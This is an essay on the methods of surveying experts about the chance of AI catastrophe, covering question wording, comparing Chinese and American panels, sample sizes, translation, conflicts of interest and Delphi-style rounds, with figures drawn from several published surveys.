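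Other changes of wording have had huge effects. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% estimate would mean very little.

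AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that AI researchers would give much lower estimates if a survey asked for odds of "1 in X" and compared AI with other rare dangers. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole-number percentage would type 0 or 1, and has no obvious reason to type 5. And if the comparison lowered estimates that much, people who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower numbers than others, but they give slightly higher ones. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test would be better. An organiser could ask a random half of a sample of AI researchers the "1 in X" version and compare their answers with the other half's.

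The wording also affects which outcome respondents have in mind. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how its respondents' probability divides between literal extinction and severe disempowerment. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Someone with that view could give 25% in the 2026 survey and a single-digit number in the 2022 tournament without contradiction.

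Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes, which 83% of respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts survey considered a substantial or extreme concern.

### Expectations about the pace of AI

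Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years has more reason to worry about a catastrophe by 2100 than someone who expects it in a century. LEAP offers the most direct evidence that expected timing matters, because the same experts gave estimates for both slow and rapid progress, and their median was 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Suppose two people accept these figures and treat the two scenarios as the only possibilities. If one gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and the other gives it a 90% chance, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. These estimates differ by more than a factor of three, even though the two people agree about the risk in each scenario.

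The panel leans away from rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicts that 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that events most resemble the rapid scenario. This figure is a forecast of panelists' opinions and not quite a probability, and the Institute corrected its report to make this clear after a critic complained. Treating it as a probability would put the overall estimate at about 3.8%.

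However, the communities' estimates would still differ if they agreed about the pace of AI progress. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters and about 20 of the AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms the world as much as that would. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the groups disagree more about whether AGI would lead to extinction within a few decades than about whether it eventually would. The follow-up question didn't define extinction, and few experts answered it.

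Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the expected pace of AI progress explains less of people's disagreement about risk than LEAP's fivefold difference might imply. The safety leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in their answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

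### Employers and professional interest

The financial incentives of people's jobs may also influence their answers, though there is little evidence that they do. Staff at AI companies have a financial reason to play down the danger of their products, while people at safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents from academia and from industry had the same median on the extinction questions, 5%.

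That comparison misses the employees with the most at stake. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies have been publishing less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits, so their researchers are probably underrepresented in the sample. Other evidence about them comes mostly from volunteers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic and has published 12 of the interviews. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Working for an AI company doesn't necessarily stop people from giving high estimates, but the interviews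 don't show what a typical employee thinks, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and included a disproportionate number from safety teams.

The closest estimate for civil society is the safety leaders' 25%, which leaves out organisations that work on more immediate harms from AI, such as discrimination. None of these studies gives a separate figure for government officials. LEAP includes policy specialists but combines their answers with those of other experts in a single median. An organiser would have to survey officials to learn whether their estimates are closer to those of the superforecasters or the AI researchers.

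## Choosing experts by country

Most groups in these surveys mix people from many countries, so their answers don't show whether specialists in one country would disagree with those in another. It is unknown whether specialists in the United States and China, which lead in developing AI, would disagree. No published study appears to have asked comparable panels of Chinese and Western specialists the same questions about AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence comes from regional breakdowns of surveys and from polls of Chinese students and the Chinese public.

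### What is known about national differences

The best-known finding is about when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

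The gap between the Asian and North American estimates depended heavily on the question. For the automation of truck driving, it was less than half a year. For the automation of AI research, the Asian estimate was 109 years and the North American estimate was 124, while the European estimate was 80.

After Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citation count, years in the field and question format, respondents with North American degrees still put the date about 2.9 times as far away as those with Asian degrees. The study did not control for employer, subfield or current country of residence, any of which might explain part of the difference.

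By 2023 the gap in timing had shrunk. Respondents with Asian degrees expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. The 2023 survey also comes closest to a regional comparison on catastrophe. On the questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 10% among respondents with Asian degrees and 5% among those with North American or European degrees.

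This is weak evidence that researchers from Asia are more worried. Because respondents favour round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can double the median. On a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every region. Respondents with Asian degrees also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 15% against 10% for North Americans. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, so the figure may not be close to China's.

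The evidence from inside China is mostly about non-specialists. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reports their April 2024 poll of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University. About 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

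How the Chinese students compare with Americans depends heavily on the wording of the question. The students look far less worried than the 1,000 US adults in a YouGov poll, 44% of whom thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But when Rethink Priorities asked US adults to rank possible causes of extinction, they put AI last, as the students did.

The students chose to take a paid online survey at two elite universities, so their answers are evidence about students like them, not about Chinese AI researchers. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than students at the other university but were less likely to think it would ever be more intelligent than humans.

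Corvino and Li also cite a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi, a professor at Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its respondents were students and scholars in AI-related fields, so they are closer to an expert panel. About three-quarters thought "strong AI" was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050, and around 90% reportedly expected it only after 2120. In the 2016 survey, Chinese-educated researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by about 2044. The two surveys defined advanced AI differently and recruited different people, so neither can be taken as the Chinese view.

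### Assigning a country

An organiser who wants a Chinese panel and an American panel first has to decide how to assign experts to them. Suppose a researcher grew up in China, took her first degree at Tsinghua and moved to California for her doctorate. She now works at an American AI laboratory and still has a Chinese passport. She would be on the Chinese panel if experts were assigned by citizenship, but on the American panel if they were assigned by employer.

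| Rule | Her panel | What the rule captures | Who is hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Chinese | Legal ties to a state | People with two passports, or who emigrated long ago |
| Residence | American | Current colleagues, and the government with power over her | People who divide their time between countries |
| Employer | American | Commercial interests and access to unreleased systems | Staff at a multinational's foreign offices |
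| Nominating government | Whichever nominates her | The trust of a government | People whom no government trusts |

Citizenship is easy to check, but it can change while an expert's knowledge and opinions stay the same. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher would leave the Chinese panel on the day she became an American citizen. Classifying experts by employer would count the Chinese staff of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing as American, although they live under Chinese law and mostly work with other people in China.

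If governments nominate the experts, a Chinese researcher working in the United States might not be on any panel. Beijing may not want someone who left to represent it, and Washington may not want someone with a Chinese passport. Governments can also nominate people for their views, so a difference between panels may only show that the governments wanted different answers. But a government will find it harder to dismiss experts it chose itself, which helps legitimacy more than accuracy.

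The AI Impacts surveys instead use the place of undergraduate study as a proxy for country of origin, which would count her as Asian. Grace and colleagues note that many of their Asian respondents now study or work elsewhere, so the 2016 gap is not between people working in China and people working in the United States.

Residence is probably the best single rule for an elicitation meant to inform governments, because it groups experts by the state whose laws they live under and the colleagues they talk to. An organiser could define it as the country where someone has worked for most of the past five years. It would also help to record each expert's citizenship, employer and place of training, because the answers of people who have moved can help explain a difference between the panels. If Chinese-educated researchers in California answer like their American colleagues, the difference probably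 has more to do with where people work than with where they studied. If they answer like researchers in Beijing, place of study is more likely to be the larger influence. This comparison is only suggestive, since people who emigrate may have had unusual opinions before they left.

### Who qualifies

The entry test should select experts equally well in every country. AI Impacts' test, which requires recent publication at a leading venue, is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. But it excludes most policy specialists, along with engineers at companies that keep their research private and security researchers who write for their own government. If one country's best experts are more likely to be in these groups, the test will produce a weaker panel for that country.

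A broader test could accept any one of several qualifications, such as a publication record, experience of testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour, or work on national AI policy. Applying it takes more judgement, so the organisers could have two screeners, one from each country, read every application with the name removed and admit only the people both accept. Each screener could then block weak candidates from the other country, but could also block good ones out of spite, so the organisers should publish how many candidates each screener rejected.

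### Quotas and matched panels

Experts from different countries also tend to differ in discipline, employer and place of training, and the effects of these differences can be mistaken for effects of country. Suppose that in both the United States and China, security specialists put the chance of some catastrophe at 2% and machine-learning researchers put it at 10%. An organiser recruits eight security specialists and two machine-learning researchers in the United States, and two security specialists and eight machine-learning researchers in China. If she averages each panel's log-odds and converts the results back into probabilities, she gets 2.8% for the American panel and 7.3% for the Chinese one. Chinese experts appear much more worried, even though experts in the same field gave the same estimate in both countries.

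Quotas prevent this. The organiser might give each panel of 50 20 machine-learning researchers, 10 security specialists, 10 economists and other social scientists, and 10 specialists in law or policy. She can then divide each discipline between universities, companies and government institutes in the same proportions in both panels. The quotas should depend on the questions, so a panel on AI-assisted bioweapons needs more biologists than one on loss of control.

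Some categories of expert don't carry over from one country to the other. Zeng Yi runs a research centre and holds posts at two state institutions, so it's unclear whether he counts as an academic, a government employee or a member of civil society. The United States has many independent AI safety nonprofits, while China has few. An organiser can leave such a category out of both panels or report it separately, but shouldn't fill it with people from state institutes and call the panels equivalent.

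In a matched panel, the organiser recruits experts in pairs who differ in country and as little else as possible. For example, an American professor of machine learning with 15 years' experience is paired with a Chinese professor of machine learning with about the same. If the experts have already answered, the organiser can use statistical controls instead, as the 2016 survey did, but these need a large sample and can only adjust for what the organiser recorded.

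Experts are hardest to match by place of training, because most people who work in China also studied there. Many Chinese researchers did doctorates in the United States and then returned, so an organiser could pair some of them with American-educated colleagues who stayed there. But recruiting only returnees would leave out the people whose opinions are most likely to be distinctively Chinese.

Matching experts across countries can make a panel less representative, because the people who have counterparts abroad may be unusual in their own country. If most of a country's AI experts work for companies and the organiser recruits mainly professors to match the other side, the panel will be a poor guide to what that country's experts think. Matched panels are better for finding out whether nationality itself affects people's estimates, but an organiser who wants to know what each government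 is likely to hear from its own advisers would do better with representative panels. With enough money, an organiser could recruit representative panels and pick out matched pairs from them.

### Language

Corvino and Li found no natural literal translation in Chinese for "transformative AI", a term for AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI". They designed their questions so that people would answer the same way in either language, but the two terms are not synonyms. Frontier AI usually means the most capable systems of the day, and someone thinking of today's chatbots may see less danger than someone imagining a system that transforms the economy. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means security, so an expert who reads a question about *anquan* may think of hackers or social stability before she thinks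 of a system that escapes human control.

The usual precaution is for one translator to put the questions into Chinese and another, who hasn't seen the original, to translate them back into English. Any discrepancy shows where the wording needs work. If some of the experts are bilingual, the organiser can run a better check by giving a random half of them the English version and the other half the Chinese version. Because the split is random, a large difference between their answers would have to come from the language.

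Running the whole exercise in English would avoid these problems, but it would limit the Chinese panel to people who work comfortably in English. Many of them read the same papers and hear the same arguments as their American counterparts, so the two panels would probably agree more than the two countries' experts do as a whole.

### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts on their panel may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that these interests had limited influence because they collected answers anonymously, reported them only in aggregate, and kept people with such interests out of the design and analysis.

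Averaging experts' estimates protects well against one biased individual but does much less against an interest that many panelists share. Errors in different directions cancel out, but if 30 of 50 experts own shares in AI companies and all give slightly low estimates, the average will be low too. National panels are especially vulnerable, because a whole panel might want its own country to win a race to build advanced AI.

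Excluding everyone with a stake in AI would remove most of the people who have worked with the newest systems. It makes more sense to ask experts to declare their employers, shareholdings, research funders and government posts, limit how many come from any one organisation, and report the results with and without those who have the most at stake. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to see her own position the same way. In an interview described by SMARTmania, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

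A panel of current employees may also be missing some of the most worried people, because employees who come to think that the danger is high and their work isn't helping may resign. Phuong's colleague Neel Nanda, for example, said in the same series that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If resigning is easier in one country than in another, these resignations will also affect the comparison between the two countries.

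The organisers' interests matter too. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, although it had no influence on the analysis. Few readers will object to that, but if a ministry in one country paid for a Chinese–American exercise and reviewed its design, the other government would have an easy reason to reject the result.

### The cost of contradicting a government or an employer

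Experts may hide their real estimates if stating them could damage their careers. Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian states may give acceptable answers for fear of the security services, and say this was difficult to control for. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. The results on the two most political questions matched the Chinese government's preferences. About 85% of students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Fear may explain these answers, but the students may also have meant them, since surveys also find high support for regulation among Americans.

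Employers can have a similar effect in any country. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an American AI company, in early September 2026 and claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, many of his colleagues and other researchers have since expressed similar views. They may have held these views for some time and only felt able to state them once somebody else had, or journalists may have started asking.

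Suppose Chinese and American experts all put the risk at 10%, but the Chinese experts report 5% to avoid trouble while the Americans answer truthfully. The organiser will find a national difference as large as the one between regions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though the experts agree. Unequal pressure therefore distorts a comparison more than pressure that affects both panels equally.

Anonymity helps, but it is hard to maintain on small panels. Saeri and colleagues named many of their experts as co-authors without disclosing who gave which answer, which worked well with a panel of 272. But if an organiser named 10 Chinese experts and reported that the only two government scientists among them had both answered 40%, anyone could tell what those two had said. The organiser could avoid this by withholding the names, not publishing figures for groups of fewer than five, or having an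 institution in a third country keep the individual answers.

None of this helps an expert who doesn't trust the organiser. Survey researchers use a technique called randomised response for such cases. Each expert secretly flips a coin before answering whether her estimate is above 10%. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the organiser can still estimate the overall share. If 70% of the panel say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the experts have an estimate above 10%.

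This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 50 experts, the margin of error on that 40% is about 25 percentage points either way, compared with about 14 if everyone had answered directly. The method also gives only yes-or-no answers, so it is more useful as a check on the main results than as a replacement. If the coin-flip version gives a much higher share than the direct question, some experts are probably not giving their real view when asked directly.

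### How many experts each panel needs

Experts in the same country disagree so much about AI catastrophe that small panels can differ by chance alone. How far they can differ depends on the spread of answers, measured by the standard deviation. Suppose the log-odds of the experts in each country have a standard deviation of 2, which is realistic and may be slightly low. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers to the main extinction question covered 19 percentage points, which fits a range from about 1% to 20%. That range is 3.21 wide in log-odds (−4.60 to −1.39). The middle half of a bell curve is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation would be about 2.4.

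With 10 experts on each panel and a standard deviation of 2, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A panel's average varies by chance with a standard error of 2 / √10, or 0.63.
2. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.63² + 0.63²), or 0.89.
3. By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That requires 1.96 standard errors, or 1.75.
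4. A difference of 1.75 in log-odds means that one panel's odds are e^1.75, or about 5.8 times, the other's.

If the typical American answer is 1% and each panel has 10 experts, the organiser can tell the panels apart only if the typical Chinese answer is above about 5.5% or far below 1%. With 50 experts on each panel, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is 0.40, so the panels need to differ by only 0.78, or a factor of 2.2 in the odds. In general, the factor for two panels of n experts is e^(1.96 × 2 × √(2/n)), where 2 is the standard deviation of the experts' log-odds.

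If the true difference is exactly at the threshold, the observed difference will fall short of it half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be larger, about 2.8 standard errors.

| Experts per panel | Smallest difference in odds that counts as real | True difference needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8-fold | 12-fold |
| 25 | 3.0-fold | 4.9-fold |
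| 50 | 2.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 100 | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |

The 2023 regional medians of 5% and 10% differ by a factor of about 2.1 in odds. If Chinese and American specialists really differed by that much, an organiser comparing panels of 10 from each country would detect the difference only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the organiser would need more than 110 experts from each country.

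Matched pairs lower the threshold a little. If the answers within each pair have a correlation of 0.3, the threshold for panels of 10 falls from 5.8-fold to about 4.3-fold. Recruiting colleagues raises it, because people who work together influence one another. Fifty experts recruited in groups of ten from five laboratories, with a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues, provide only as much information as about 18 unconnected people, so the threshold rises from 2.2-fold to 3.7-fold. Experts also influence one another in discussion, so the organisers should compare the panels on the answers given beforehand.

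A small study is most misleading when it finds no difference between countries. If panels of 10 experts from two countries gave the same average, the odds that typical experts in those countries would give could still differ almost sixfold in either direction. Diplomats might then announce that the two countries' experts agree.

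## Writing the questions and running the rounds

Two national panels can seem to disagree because their members interpreted the question differently. If the American experts take "AI catastrophe" to mean an engineered virus and the Chinese experts take it to mean a breakdown of public order, their estimates can't be compared. Careful wording prevents some of this, and rounds of feedback help experts find out what the others had in mind.

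### A test a stranger could apply

A good question lets someone who had no part in the study decide from public evidence whether the event happened. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2035?" fails because careful judges could disagree about what counts as a catastrophe and whether AI caused it. A better version might be "Before 1 January 2036, will more than one million people die within 12 months in an event that would not have happened without an AI system?" The organisers should also name the records to be used and the people who will decide, such as one judge from each participating country and one from a country not taking part.

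Causation is the hardest part to define. Suppose a terrorist group kills two million people with a virus, and investigators find that it used a chatbot for one of forty laboratory steps. Or suppose a government starts a war after an AI system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, but its generals had wanted a war anyway. An organiser could write a dozen such cases and ask people in the US and China who haven't worked on the study whether AI caused each catastrophe. If most American testers say yes to the virus case and most Chinese testers say no, the question needs more work.

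Saeri and colleagues tested their questions on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a financial catastrophe, since some of the risks already cause that much damage every year. The team raised it to $100 billion but left the level below at $100 million to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls between the two levels.

Their scale also has a problem that matters more for an international panel. It covers ten areas of harm, and the top level includes "authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state. Chinese and American experts may disagree about what these terms mean, and some Chinese experts may not feel free to answer at all. Deaths and dollar losses are easier to define consistently across countries, but using only those would miss political harms that many experts worry about. It would be better to ask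 about political harms in a separate question than to include them in one definition of catastrophe.

### Translation

Back-translation catches wrong words, but it can miss a correct word that has a second meaning. If a translator renders "AI safety" with *anquan*, which also means "security", a second translator may well turn it back into "AI safety", and nobody will notice that some Chinese readers thought the question was about hacking. Giving testers in both languages the same invented cases is a better check, because it shows how they apply the question.

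Drafting the two versions together also helps, because the organisers can still change the English when a phrase has no good Chinese equivalent. Corvino and Li had this problem with "transformative AI". Organisers could describe the system in both languages, for example as "AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer", instead of looking for the nearest term.

Large numbers can be mistranslated because Chinese groups them by the ten thousand (*wan*) and the hundred million (*yi*). For example, $100 billion becomes 1,000 *yi*, and one missing or extra zero changes the threshold tenfold. Printing the figure in full beside the words avoids this. Both panels should also answer in the same format, since asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage may change people's estimates enormously.

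### Assumptions about policy

The risk from AI depends partly on what governments do about it, and experts in different countries may expect different policies. Suppose an American and a Chinese expert agree that the chance of some catastrophe is 15% without a treaty and 5% with one. The American thinks a treaty is 20% likely and the Chinese expert thinks it is 80% likely. If the organiser asks only for the overall risk, the American will say 13% and the Chinese expert 7%. The organiser could mistake this gap for a disagreement about AI, when it comes entirely from their different expectations about the treaty.

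The solution is to ask for the risk under each policy separately. Saeri and colleagues did this with two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The team kept the second description short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. The team acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

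In a study across countries, that vagueness could make national groups appear to disagree because they pictured different policies. For example, Chinese experts might imagine a licensing system and American experts a voluntary code. A short list of measures, such as independent tests before release and a duty to report serious incidents, would narrow the range of policies they picture, though experts would still have to guess how well each government would enforce the measures.

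### The LEAP reporting error

Even when a question is well worded, organisers can mislead readers by describing the answers wrongly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

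Suppose two experts both answer 23%. One is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and the second sees a 23% chance, but both give the same answer. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning the election.

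The original wording also omitted that panelists would choose the best match among three options. The rapid scenario included Pulitzer-worthy novels written by AI, new cures for cancer and years of research done in days or weeks. A panelist might choose it in 2030 even if only some of these had happened.

The corrected report avoids both problems. The question had a sensible purpose, since no official statistic will show which scenario the world most resembles, and the panel's vote gives a definite answer. Organisers can avoid this kind of mistake by writing the sentence that will report the result, with a blank for the number, while they are drafting the question. Experts in each country can then check that the sentence describes what they were asked. This matters more when governments are involved, because officials will probably read a translated summary and not the questionnaire.

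### Splitting a large question into parts

Few people have experience that helps them estimate the total harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but many more know how often criminals get into a company's network. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, therefore breaks a large question into smaller ones. It published its six-step method in December 2025 as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

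1. The modellers choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks this gave them 560 possible combinations, which they cut down by dropping the implausible ones and favouring those that past incidents or new AI abilities made important.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attempt must get through, and the damage if it succeeds.
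3. They estimate every part for a world in which attackers don't use AI, relying on past incidents where they can.
4. They choose tests of AI ability that bear on each part.
5. They ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model that could pass those tests up to a given difficulty.
6. They combine the parts by Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the total harm.

The following invented numbers show how the parts fit together for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

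| Part | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $259 million |

Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts, of which 6% succeed (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4), so there are 120 successful attacks. With AI, they make 3,600 attempts, of which 12% succeed, so there are 432. None of the six parts rises by more than half, but the number of successful attacks is 3.6 times as high. An expert asked only about the total could easily miss this.

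Small errors multiply in the same way. An expert who is 25% too high on all six parts would overestimate the total by a factor of 3.8. The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose each of three steps works 80% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences and 20% of the time against the half with strong defences. Multiplying the 50% average for each step gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed. The true figure is 26%, because attackers who get past the first step have usually found a weak target. SaferAI avoids this mistake by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

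Splitting a question too finely can also make the answer worse. An expert who estimates whether a spy agency will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such attacks. If the organiser asks about only three ways of getting in, the model leaves out the others. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, and their combined numbers may then not match any attack that could really happen. SaferAI's modellers stop splitting when choosing the sub-steps would cause more error than leaving experts to consider every route at once.

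SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. It expects the method to work for biological weapons and loss of control too, but makes no such claim for gradual harms such as job losses. It also warns that its estimates are probably too low where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and those events matter most in a study of catastrophe.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects its estimates with the IDEA protocol, whose four steps are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

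1. Investigate. Each expert receives the model of the attack, the evidence on past incidents and the tests of AI ability. She then gives her own estimates and writes down her reasons.
2. Discuss. The organisers collect the estimates and look for the largest disagreements. All the experts then discuss those, and superforecasters question their reasoning.
3. Estimate. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and gives a second estimate. She doesn't have to change her mind, and the group doesn't have to agree.
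4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates and show the result to the experts, who can comment on it.

Each estimate takes four questions. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess, and finally how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. The order is meant to reduce overconfidence, because someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay too close to it. Asking for her confidence also lets the organisers compare ranges from different experts, since one may be 60% sure of "20% to 60%" and another 95% sure of the same range.

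SaferAI brings AI into the estimate with a series of increasingly hard tasks, as in Malcolm Murray's cyberattack study. For each of about five tasks, the expert imagines that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times in ten. She then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with that AI model could write a certain kind of malicious software. The risk model for one scenario can have tens of parts, so estimating them can take an expert up to a month part-time. An international exercise would have to limit the number of scenarios, since few scientists or officials can spare that long for each one.

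### What happens in a Delphi round

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer the questions in rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone the group's answers and arguments without names, so each expert can see how far her answers are from the others', and why, before she answers again. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing much or they have run the planned number of rounds.

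Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to a famous professor or a senior official, and lets them change their minds without losing face. It is especially useful when the experts come from rival states, because they can accept an argument without knowing it came from the other side. But they also can't ask whoever made it what they meant. IDEA's discussion allows such questions, but experts who speak in front of the others give up some of their anonymity.

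Feedback is meant to give experts facts and arguments they hadn't considered, and to show them when they have misread the question. If an expert puts a risk at 40% and her written reason shows that she counted deaths from ordinary cybercrime, she can correct her answer once she sees how the others read the question.

The organisers influence the answers through the feedback they choose. Saeri and colleagues sent their experts charts of the group's ratings and the written comments, below a summary that an AI system wrote at least in part. Most people read the arguments in the summary first, so in an international study someone from each country should check it before it goes out.

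### The 272-expert study

The large Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, included 272 experts from 37 countries. The team recruited them through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It could track only the invitations and referrals, which reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so presumably came through the form and the networks, for which the response rate is unknown.

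Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance to qualify. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all three. Most experts rated only some of the 24 risks, because the team asked them to judge a risk's severity only if they said they knew the subject. As a result, 163 experts were eligible to rate the risk from AI systems whose workings nobody can explain, but only 34 were eligible for environmental harm.

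For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of the two policy scenarios. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" gave that outcome a 20% chance within five years. The figures below are the averages for four of the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
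| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks, but the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for each and above 10% for five. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the largest risks fell most. Experts may think they are easier to reduce, work on reducing them may already be under way, or higher estimates may have more room to fall. The last can't be the full explanation, since the estimate for competitive races started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities but fell by about as many points.

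These percentages can't be added up to give the chance of at least one AI catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the outcomes are probably linked. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

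The sample is the study's main weakness for comparing countries. Of the 211 experts who gave their region, 167 (79%) came from Europe or North America, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the panel included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and staff of South Korea's AI safety institute. But 17 experts, each rating only some of the risks, are too few to show what experts in any one Asian country think.

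The experts were also specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues respond that their estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting sites. That isn't very reassuring, because a factor of ten either way from 21.5% covers the range from about 2% to 100%.

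### Whether discussion closes gaps

Saeri and colleagues found that, after three rounds, experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They suggest resolving such disagreements through adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this with 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap narrowed only from 5.8 to 5.3.

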